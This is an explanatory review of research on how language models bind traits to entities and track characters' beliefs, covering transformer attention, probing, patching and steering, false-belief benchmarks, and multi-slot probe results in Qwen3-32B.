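# How language models track several entities and viewpoints in context, and the limits of their internal representations

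## What it takes for a language model to keep several people and things apart

A language model is a neural network that continues text by scoring every word or piece of a word that could come next. Most texts mention more than one person or thing, so a model that answers questions about a text has to track which properties belong to which person or thing. When the text is a story or a conversation, the model also has to track who believes what.

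Researchers study this ability by asking a model questions and scoring its answers. They also examine or alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. This second approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior.

### The binding problem

People can effortlessly tell a picture of a red square and a blue circle from a picture of a blue square and a red circle, as Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Slot Machines*. A neural network can easily lose this distinction. If it has one pattern of activity for each feature and represents a scene by adding the patterns up, the first picture gives red + square + blue + circle, and the second gives blue + square + red + circle, which is the same sum. The sum contains every feature but doesn't determine which color goes with which shape.

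Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, discuss this failure under its older name, the "superposition catastrophe", and trace a simple form of it to work by Rosenblatt in 1961. To avoid it, a system has to solve the binding problem, which means representing which features belong together, even in combinations it has never encountered. Greff and colleagues argue that this is difficult for an ordinary network because training fixes the routes information takes, which leaves the network little freedom to combine features differently for each new input.

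The same problem arises in text. Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments use sentences such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny." Alice, Bob and Carol are entities, the people or things that the text describes. Tall, cool and funny are attributes, the properties it gives them. Binding means representing that "tall" goes with Alice and "cool" with Bob. A model that represented only the three names and three traits could not identify who is tall.

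The model also cannot have learned the answer in training, because this Alice exists only in this text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) conclude in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that binding must therefore sit in the model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text, and not in its weights, which are fixed after training. In their example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, it needs the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which the weights can supply, and the link between Bob and Thailand, which only the activations can supply.

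### How a transformer processes the example

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. If every name and trait is a single token, the running example has twelve tokens (nine words and three periods). The model keeps a separate vector at each token's position. In a large model, each vector is a list of thousands of numbers. At the start, it encodes little more than the token and its position.

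The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, the open-weight model that Bogdan and Lindsey study most, has 64. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly pictures a transformer as a set of parallel streams, one for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

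$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its share. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another learned matrix and adds the result to the stream. It can combine information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

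Moving information between positions is the job of attention. An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a drawer and the value like the drawer's contents. To update position $t$, the head compares the query there with the key at each available position $t'$ and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

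$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then mixes the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at $t$. Because the weights depend on the text, the routes that information takes through a transformer change with the input, unlike those in an ordinary network.

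Suppose the running example continues with "The tall character is named". The model has to produce a name from the vector at the last position. Say that one head's query there scores 3 against the key at "tall" in the first sentence and 0 against the keys at "cool" and "funny". If we ignore the other positions, softmax gives "tall" about 91% of the weight and the other two about 4.5% each, so the head mostly retrieves the value from "tall". That value must contain the name or something that leads to it for the model to answer "Alice". In the simplest case, the model has stored "Alice" itself at that position. It might instead store an abstract marker, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID, and attach the same marker to the name.

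After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the continuation.

### Why "Alice" cannot hold "tall"

In these models, the token at position $t$ can attend only to positions 1 to $t$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model writes from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet when it writes, and training has to imitate that condition. During training, a mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

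In the running example, "Alice" is at position 1 and "tall" is at position 3. No attention head can move information from "tall" back to "Alice", so the vector at "Alice" is the same in every layer whether the text continues "is tall" or "is short". The first token is the most limited, since it can attend only to itself. *BOS Summary* (2026) aims to relax this limitation. A head at "tall" can attend to the earlier "Alice" and store the name with the trait. The period at the end of the sentence can also store both.

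What a model can store at a name depends on where the name appears in the text. In "The tall one is Alice", the name comes after the trait, so the model can store the trait there. If "Alice" appears again ten sentences later, the model can store everything the text has said about her so far at that second mention.

The rule also means that Bob's positions can hold information about Alice, but Alice's cannot hold information about Bob. By the end of the second sentence, a single vector might contain Alice, tall, Bob and cool, and a plain sum of the four would have the same ambiguity as the square and the circle. A model that stores information about two people at one position needs different directions for "the current person is tall" and "the previous person is tall". Bogdan and Lindsey call these separate sets of directions slots.

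Questions usually come after the text they are about. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) observes that a model with a causal mask processes the opening sentences without any information about the question at the end. The model also cannot revise the vectors at those positions later, which is why software can store and reuse their keys and values. To answer a question such as "Who is tall?", the model has to use what the earlier positions already contain and do the remaining work from the question onward.

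### Viewpoints: binding a belief to its holder

If the example also says "Bob believes that Alice is short," the text connects Alice with two incompatible heights. This isn't a contradiction, because one is what Bob believes and the other is a fact of the story. A model that bound "short" to Alice but lost track of Bob would confuse his belief with the facts.

Philosophers have a standard form for such sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "S A that P". S is a subject, A is an attitude such as believing, hoping or doubting, and P is a sentence that expresses a proposition. A proposition is something that can be true or false, like *Alice is short*. One person may believe a proposition that another doubts and a third fears.

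Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a list of active concepts cannot replace this structure. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know the full proposition, we don't know whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers is mainly concerned with an AI system's own attitudes, and he suggests less loaded words such as "models" and "goals" for readers who doubt that a machine believes anything. His point about structure also applies to the attitudes of characters in a text, even if those readers are right, because a model can represent that Bob believes something without having beliefs itself.

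A viewpoint is a set of propositions tied to a holder. Tracking a proposition in a viewpoint takes two bindings, while tracking a plain fact takes one. If Bob thinks Alice is short, the model has to bind "short" to Alice and the proposition *Alice is short* to Bob. Change over time makes this harder. Suppose Alice puts a peach in Box 1 and leaves the room, and Bob then moves it to Box 2. Alice now has a false belief, so a model that follows the story has to update its record of where the peach is but not its record of where Alice thinks it is.

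### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the text from a model's internal vectors. To test whether the vector at Bob's trait word contains information about Alice's trait, they would write thousands of three-person lists with traits drawn at random, run the model on each, and save that vector from a middle layer. They would label each saved vector $h$ with the trait of the person before Bob. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives one probability per trait, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, leaving the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new lists. Because the traits are random, Bob's trait doesn't help predict Alice's, so a probe that names Alice's trait well above chance must be using information carried over from the earlier sentence. Barez and colleagues recommend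 also comparing the probe with a control probe trained on random labels. If the control does nearly as well, the probe's success reflects its own flexibility more than the content of the vectors.

Patching replaces vectors in one run of a model with vectors from a run on another text. Let the target text be the running example followed by "The tall character is named", for which the right answer is Alice. Let the source text be the same except that it swaps two traits: "Alice is funny. Bob is cool. Carol is tall." Here the right answer is Carol. The procedure, in the form Feng and Steinhardt describe, has four steps:

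1. Run the model on the target text and save its vectors.
2. Run it on the source text and save those too.
3. Put the source vectors into the target run at chosen positions, for instance those of Alice's and Carol's sentences, and keep everything else in the target's description of the characters as it was.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its scores for "Alice" and "Carol" with the scores from the untouched run.

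If the score for "Carol" rises and the score for "Alice" falls, the vectors at those positions carry a binding that affects the answer. Swapping two traits instead of changing one ensures that both texts contain a tall character. The rest is kept fixed because a change in Alice's sentence would otherwise spread to Bob's and make the effect harder to locate. A researcher can also patch the positions of "Bob is cool" alone. Those words are the same in both texts, so any difference between their saved vectors comes from what those positions took in about Alice. A patch can also cover only the keys, which influence whether attention selects a position, or only the values, which determine what information it retrieves from there. Some authors call patching an interchange intervention.

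Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's vectors and needs no second text at the moment of the test. A common way to find the direction is to average the vectors at the trait word over many lists where the person is short, then subtract the same average for lists where the person is tall. Researchers multiply the resulting direction $v$ by a strength $\alpha$ and add it to the stream at "tall", so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Then they ask the model whether Alice is tall. A patch carries over everything that differs between two runs, including conclusions the model has already computed from the changed fact, whereas a steering vector is meant to change only the fact. But Barez and colleagues warn that a direction can affect several features at once, or work in one kind of text and fail in another. Too much strength also damages the output generally, so Bogdan and Lindsey test both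 adding and subtracting the vector. If both push the answer the same way, general disruption is the likelier cause.

### Encoded, decodable, used

Consider once more the vector at "cool", and ask about Alice's height.

Her height is *encoded* there if the vector differs systematically between texts in which she is tall and texts in which she is short. This is a weak condition, since many earlier words probably leave some trace at later positions. Her height is *decodable* there if a probe can predict it from the vector, which depends partly on the probe. A simple probe may miss information that is present in a complicated form, so low accuracy does not prove absence. A very flexible probe can compute her height from incidental clues. Barez and colleagues describe such a property as computable from the representation without being encoded in it in any meaningful sense. The main reason for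 preferring linear probes is to avoid this.

Decodability also does not measure how much of the vector a property accounts for. To measure this, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual procedure with an "encoding probe", which reconstructs a model's vectors from known properties and measures how much each property contributes. A property can be easy to decode but contribute very little to the reconstruction.

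Alice's height at "cool" is *used* if it affects what the model goes on to compute. Probes can't establish this because, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, they measure whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. Hu, Jiang and colleagues make this limit one of their principles for the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). They draw on neuroscience, where experimenters can often read more information out of a brain region than the rest of the brain does. To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change that information, by patching or steering, and observe the effect on the output.

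When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may still have used the information the probe detects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example, adapted here to the present case with invented numbers. A model always gives "Alice" a score of 5. It gives "Bob" a score of 4 when Bob is the tall one and 1 when he is not. It answers "Alice" every time and is wrong whenever Bob is tall, while a probe on its final vector could be right every time. The information did reach the scores, since Bob's score fully distinguishes the two cases, and was lost only when the model picked the highest score. An experimenter who patched this model would therefore miss the effect by counting changed answers but find it by measuring scores.

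Intervention results can also be ambiguous. When a patch doesn't change the answer, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or later components may compensate for the patch. When a patch does change the answer, Hu and colleagues would say that the patched vector is causally relevant but that its role is still unknown. It might supply Alice's name, or it might only help attention find where the name is.

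Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on the task. Information about Alice at Bob's position could help the model answer "Who came after Alice?" but play no part in "Who is tall?", which it can answer from Alice's own sentence. Anyone who claims that a model uses or ignores some information therefore has to say which question the model was answering.

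## What models' answers show about tracking entities and beliefs

Outsiders can score a commercial model's answers even when they cannot inspect its internal vectors, so much of the evidence on the strongest models comes from scored answers.

### Two facts that share one word

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether models can attach two facts to the same word. They used pairs of sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." This pair contains four facts: Alice prepares food, Bob consumes food, Bob prepares drinks and Alice consumes drinks. They wrote the start of the model's answer (a "prefill"), such as "Bob is the one who prepares", and checked whether the model continued with "food" or "drinks". They used 100 pairs of sentences and four prefills per pair, one for each fact, which made 400 prompts. Guessing between the two objects would be right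 half the time.

These sentences are hard for a transformer because of their word order. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the vectors at "Alice prepares" can't contain the object. The model can first connect Alice, preparing and food at "food" itself, which is also where it can first connect Bob, consuming and food. It therefore has to store both bindings at "food" or a later token, such as the period. A plain sum of the words there would be as ambiguous as it is for the red square and the blue circle, since "Bob prepares and Alice consumes food" gives the same sum.

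Although the sentences strongly favor storing two bindings in one place, a model could in principle avoid doing so. Each sentence has only one object, so the model could mark both "Bob prepares" and "drinks" as belonging to the second sentence, and use that marker to match them when the question comes.

Bogdan and Lindsey ran two controls. In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). In the flipped version, the object comes first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model can store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob".

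Most models were almost perfect on the separated version, and they did much better on the flipped version than on the original. On the original, Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the comparison, scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also gave many wrong answers, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled too. In every family, the more capable model did better. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Anthropic and Google have since replaced both with newer models.

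A model can average 75% without ever holding two bindings on one word, so Bogdan and Lindsey don't count scores up to that level as success. For example, a model that stores only one fact per object, such as that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks, would answer those two questions correctly and guess on the two about preparing. On average, it would get three out of four right. Even a higher score isn't quite proof of two bindings, because whoever consumes the drinks in these sentences also prepares the food, so a model could work out the missing facts by elimination.

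The near-perfect scores on the separated version rule out some explanations for the failures, such as models being unable to keep four facts apart or not understanding the prefill. But rare syntax could still be the cause. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is an unusual construction, which linguists call right-node raising, while both controls use common ones. A model trained on few examples of the construction might misread it for that reason alone, and a model with more training might misread it less. Testing an equally rare construction with only one fact per object would help show whether rarity explains the failures.

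The prefill also makes the model produce the object as its next token, so it cannot reason in writing first. Writing out its reasoning might help by splitting the sentence in two, so the same model could do better in ordinary use. Bogdan and Lindsey discarded trials in which the next token was neither object, up to 21% of them for some models.

Bogdan and Lindsey saw only the best models' answers, so their three explanations of how those models succeed are conjecture. A model might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector and store it at "food" alongside another for "Bob consumes". It might keep each name and its verb together in a separate slot. Or it might avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the period.

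### Stories about false beliefs

The standard test of belief tracking is the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for children in the 1980s. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes the usual version, which works like the story of Alice and the peach. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will expect to find it. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states "theory of mind".

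Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT models solved false-belief tasks about as often as young children, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). But Ullman had already found in 2023 that small changes to the stories made models fail. Such stories are also common in training text, so a model may have learned the plot and its usual answer.

Careful design can remove some of these shortcuts. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 scenarios that a search did not find in the training data of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models. In half of the versions, the character sees the object move, so always assuming a false belief doesn't work. The order in which the story mentions the two places also varies, so always naming the first or most recently mentioned place fails too. People answer the false-belief versions correctly 83%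 of the time. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knows.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for stories that a model answers questions about incorrectly. Its program, ExploreToM, builds each story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling another person something. After each action, it updates a record of where everything is and who knows what, and it uses this record to determine the correct answers. An action can have a secret witness, or a bystander too distracted to notice it. The program tests many partial stories on the target model and prioritizes extending those that produce the most wrong answers.

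On stories found this way, accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Later papers often repeat these two figures, which are each model's worst result across 18 sets of stories. On other sets, GPT-4o reached 77% and Llama 75%. The program had also picked the stories because they were hard for that model. The results therefore show that these two models from 2024 can fail on simple stories, but not how often they would fail on ordinary ones. *OSCToM* (2026) extends the adversarial approach to beliefs about beliefs.

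Some of these errors may arise mainly because models lose track of the story itself. Sclar and colleagues found that models were also unreliable at tracking the state of a story, such as where an object is, which researchers often test separately with objects in boxes. A model that has lost track of an object will have trouble working out who has a false belief about it.

Newer models do much better on the classic stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 Mini three stories about a character's belief and three about a belief about a belief. Only Grok 3 Mini made a mistake, when it merged what two characters knew. The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. The models handled most of them, but nearly all failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story,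 Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count that as wrong and suggest that the relevant detail is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Presumably they mean that the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that the flower was gone.

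They also found that Claude did better on altered stories when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, it claimed that a man who had just filled a box with toys and labeled it "nike shoes" would believe his own label. When they asked why, it corrected itself. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 mostly do no better than comparable models without reasoning on theory-of-mind tests. On Hi-ToM, a test with beliefs nested inside other beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 did much better once the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the format caused part of its difficulty. Hi-ToM is still hard for small open models. Three of them scored between 32.6% and 41.4% on questions with 15 options in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß,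 2026).

### When the user is the one who is wrong

In conversation, the person with the false belief may be the user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models separate belief, knowledge and fact. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarizes the later journal version, which covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. Newer models (GPT-4o and later) judged plain statements true or false with about 91% accuracy, but they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was only 1.6%. This is good evidence against a general failure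 of binding, because the newer models can attach a false proposition to Mary almost as well as a true one. When the false belief was the user's, they tended to correct the mistake instead of answering the question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested 10 open-weight models on 500 true and 500 false claims, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points higher. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher for false claims. This reversal makes sense if models are checking whether the claim is true instead of what the user believes about it. A model that judges a claim false would then agree that the user doubts it, which is the correct answer.

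Their other results support this explanation. In about 43% of a sample of written reasoning texts, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When they did this on false claims, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% otherwise. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think". Telling the models that they must fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

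"Yes" is always the correct answer in this task, so an instruction could raise the score just by making a model more likely to say "yes". Nguyen and Salim checked for this in a separate experiment by weakening attention from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognizing the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. A simple bias toward "yes" would have lowered the second score more. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects, so this is good evidence only about Llama 3.1 8B.

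### Recognizing ignorance and predicting what follows from it

A model may also be right about what a character knows and wrong about what the character will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories to test this. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. They ask models whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. They have since added newer models, including GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of their 21 models.

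| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below what guessing would produce. It usually judged people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows. Writing out its reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. In another story, Emily hides a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbor would want to stay safe from the snake, and predicted that the neighbor would call animal control.

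Reminding models of their own answers helped more. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's answer back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on behavior and 42.2% on judgment. So a model's correct statement that Mary doesn't know about the mold can improve its prediction, but often only if someone puts that statement in the prompt. The reminder also hints that Mary's knowledge matters, and these results don't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of the information.

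Saxena and colleagues repeated the test on small models in 2026 and got a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on questions about what the character knows and 28.9% on questions about what the character will do. A reminder raised the second score to 63.2%, and adding a little training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. Putting the answered question in the prompt instead of training on it raised the behavior score to 66.0% but lowered the judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

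The percentages depend heavily on procedure. For the same Llama model, Gu and colleagues measured 88.1% on knowledge, 38.5% on behavior and 54.6% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues counted whichever option the model assigned the higher probability as its answer, which may account for part of the difference. Both studies found a gap between knowledge and behavior, but the judgment score was slightly above chance in the earlier study and well below it in the later one.

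### Reliability on questions that people find easy

None of these belief tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a general test of 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as counting objects, following arrows and tracking things through a series of moves. None of its 20 categories is about characters' beliefs. It includes only questions that some earlier model had failed, so it is harder for models than an ordinary sample of easy questions would be. Individual people got 90.8% right on the subset they tried.

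The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. For a stricter test, Kelly and colleagues grouped each question with three close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on this test, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% to 73.7%. Even a model that made independent mistakes 1% of the time would pass only about 85% of the groups.

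Most of the remaining errors are in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% by the strict standard. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, much as Claude did with Adu's flower. Reasoning effort also greatly affected some models' scores on text. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on math and symbol tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when the researchers cut its effort from high to low. A recent model's high score with reasoning therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would do on the shared-object test, where it has to answer immediately.

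### What answers alone cannot show

A model can give the right answers without using the story at all. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) tested models on stories in which someone says something hurtful or awkward without knowing the context. They asked whether the speaker knew, and the correct answer was always no. LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score, but so would a model that attributes ignorance to everybody. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new versions, including some that implied the speaker did know, and found that LLaMA2-70B's advantage was illusory.

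Better controls can exclude a shortcut like that, but different computations can still lead to the same correct answer. Sahin and colleagues list three that could solve a false-belief story: machinery specialized for reasoning about other minds, recall of a memorized plot, and a general way of tracking states that works equally well for things without minds. The shared-object test has the same limitation, since all three of Bogdan and Lindsey's suggestions for "food" predict the same correct answers.

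Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Suppose a model answers that Mary is unaware of the mold but, in a fresh prompt, predicts that she will report it. The model may represent her ignorance during the prediction but fail to use it, or it may infer what she knows only when asked. The success of reminders fits both explanations, because a reminder supplies the information either way. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to probe the model's vectors during the prediction and then intervene on them.

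## What probes can read from a single token

A probe can show that a model has information even when the model's answers don't reflect it. Bogdan and Lindsey trained a probe to find out how many characters' traits a model keeps in the vector at a single token.

### A probe with several slots

The dataset contains 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as brave, honest or calm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the four-sentence descriptions, which imply the trait without naming it. George, for example, collects smooth stones and watches raindrops slide slowly down windows, so he is presumably calm.

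They ran Qwen3-32B on each prompt and saved the residual stream at layer 45 of 64, at the period ending each sentence. Early tests had suggested that traits were easier to read at these periods than at random tokens. Each character's description has four sentences, so a prompt with eight characters gives 32 vectors.

At each period, the probe must predict the trait of every character described so far. In the third description, for example, it must predict three traits from each vector. A whole prompt therefore yields 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 labeled examples.

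An ordinary linear probe can't do this, since it gives one answer per vector and would name the same trait for all three characters. The multi-slot probe instead has $K$ linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share. It also has one router per character, which determines how much each slot counts toward that character's prediction. For character $e$ and the vector $h_t$ at token $t$, it computes

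$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\right)$$

Here $R_e$ contains the router's weights, and $\alpha_{e,t}$ contains the share the router gives to each slot. Slot $k$ has weights $W_k$ and trait scores $z_{k,t}$, and $p_{e,t}$ contains the final probability of each trait.

This calculation uses invented numbers for the period after "Bob is cool" in the running example, with two slots and three traits. From the vector at that token, the first slot gives "cool" a score of 4 and the second gives "tall" a score of 4, with all other scores 0. Alice's router outputs 0 and 2.2, which softmax turns into shares of 10% and 90%. Her score for "tall" is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and her score for "cool" is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4. The final softmax gives "tall" a probability of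 about 94%. If Bob's router has the opposite shares, the same vector gives "cool" a probability of about 94% for him.

Training adjusts all the slots and routers together to make the correct traits more probable. The training labels don't assign any slot to the current or the previous character, so the probe has to learn any such division. The routers also have to infer from the vector alone whose description the token belongs to. Bogdan and Lindsey held out a fifth of the prompts for testing and kept all the vectors from a prompt on the same side of the split.

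### The current character and the one before

The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. It did much worse on characters further back, except for the first one, whose trait remained readable deep into the list. The routers learned to use one slot (the current-entity slot) for the character the text was describing and another (the prior-entity slot) for the one just before. The other two slots in the main four-slot probe had no such clear roles.

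The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all characters and tokens, for probes with different numbers of slots.

| Number of slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| 6 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| 7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 51.3 |

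These averages look low because most of the predictions are about distant characters. There are 36 ways to pair the character being described with the character the probe reports on. In 8 of them the probe reports on the current character, and in 7 it reports on the one just before. If all 36 count equally, a probe that always got the current character right and guessed on the rest would score about 27%. One that also got the previous character right would score about 46%. The scores for one and two slots are close to these figures in all three models. The third slot mainly helps with the first character in the list.

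Model size can't fully explain how strongly a model represents earlier characters. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude from the two Qwen models that larger models represent these characters more strongly, and the gap between the two models' scores grows from 1 percentage point with one slot to 6 with four. But with four slots, Llama-3.3-70B scores only slightly above the smaller Qwen model, despite being more than twice the size of Qwen3-32B.

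The two main slots read different directions in the vector. Their weights correlate at only .11, where 1 would mean that they read the same directions. To compare the slots' internal structure, Bogdan and Lindsey measured how similar the weights are within each slot for every pair of traits, such as "calm" and "patient", then correlated one slot's similarities with the other's and got .34. If the prior-entity slot were a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, this correlation would be close to 1, because rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the angles between them. Noise in the weights lowers both correlations somewhat, and comparing two probes trained on separate halves of the prompts would show by how much.

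The probe's unusual design could have produced this pattern, so Bogdan and Lindsey also trained 144 independent linear classifiers, one for each combination of a period and a character described so far. These had no routers and shared no weights, but the current character was still the easiest to read, followed by the previous one, and the first remained readable. Their average accuracy was lower, at 50.3%, probably because each classifier learned from only one position in the list, while the multi-slot probe learned from all of them. The results also make it unlikely that distant characters were strongly encoded in directions the four slots missed, although a linear classifier would still miss information in a more complicated form.

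It is less certain that the probe reads the traits themselves. The descriptions come from a shared pool, and if the same ones appear in training and test prompts, the probe may partly be recognizing descriptions. Recognizing Alice's description at Bob's tokens would still show that information about her had moved there, but not that the model had inferred that she is calm. Each router is also tied to a position in the list, so the probe can identify the second character as calm but not as Alice. Propositional probes are designed to read out a whole fact, such as *Alice is calm*.

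The same two slots appear when a user and an assistant take turns describing characters. Bogdan and Lindsey's interventions suggest that whether the model uses the prior-entity slot depends on the question it has to answer.

### Probes for what a character believes

Researchers had already used probes to look for characters' beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, took their stories from BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind questions built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. After the story comes a statement about what the pitcher contains. That gives four cases:

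| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

One study trained two linear probes for each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, one to predict whether a statement is true and the other to predict whether a character believes it. Both probes read the head's output at the last token. Truth could be predicted accurately from many heads outside the earliest layers. For the character's belief, the probes did no better than guessing on most heads, but they reached more than 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

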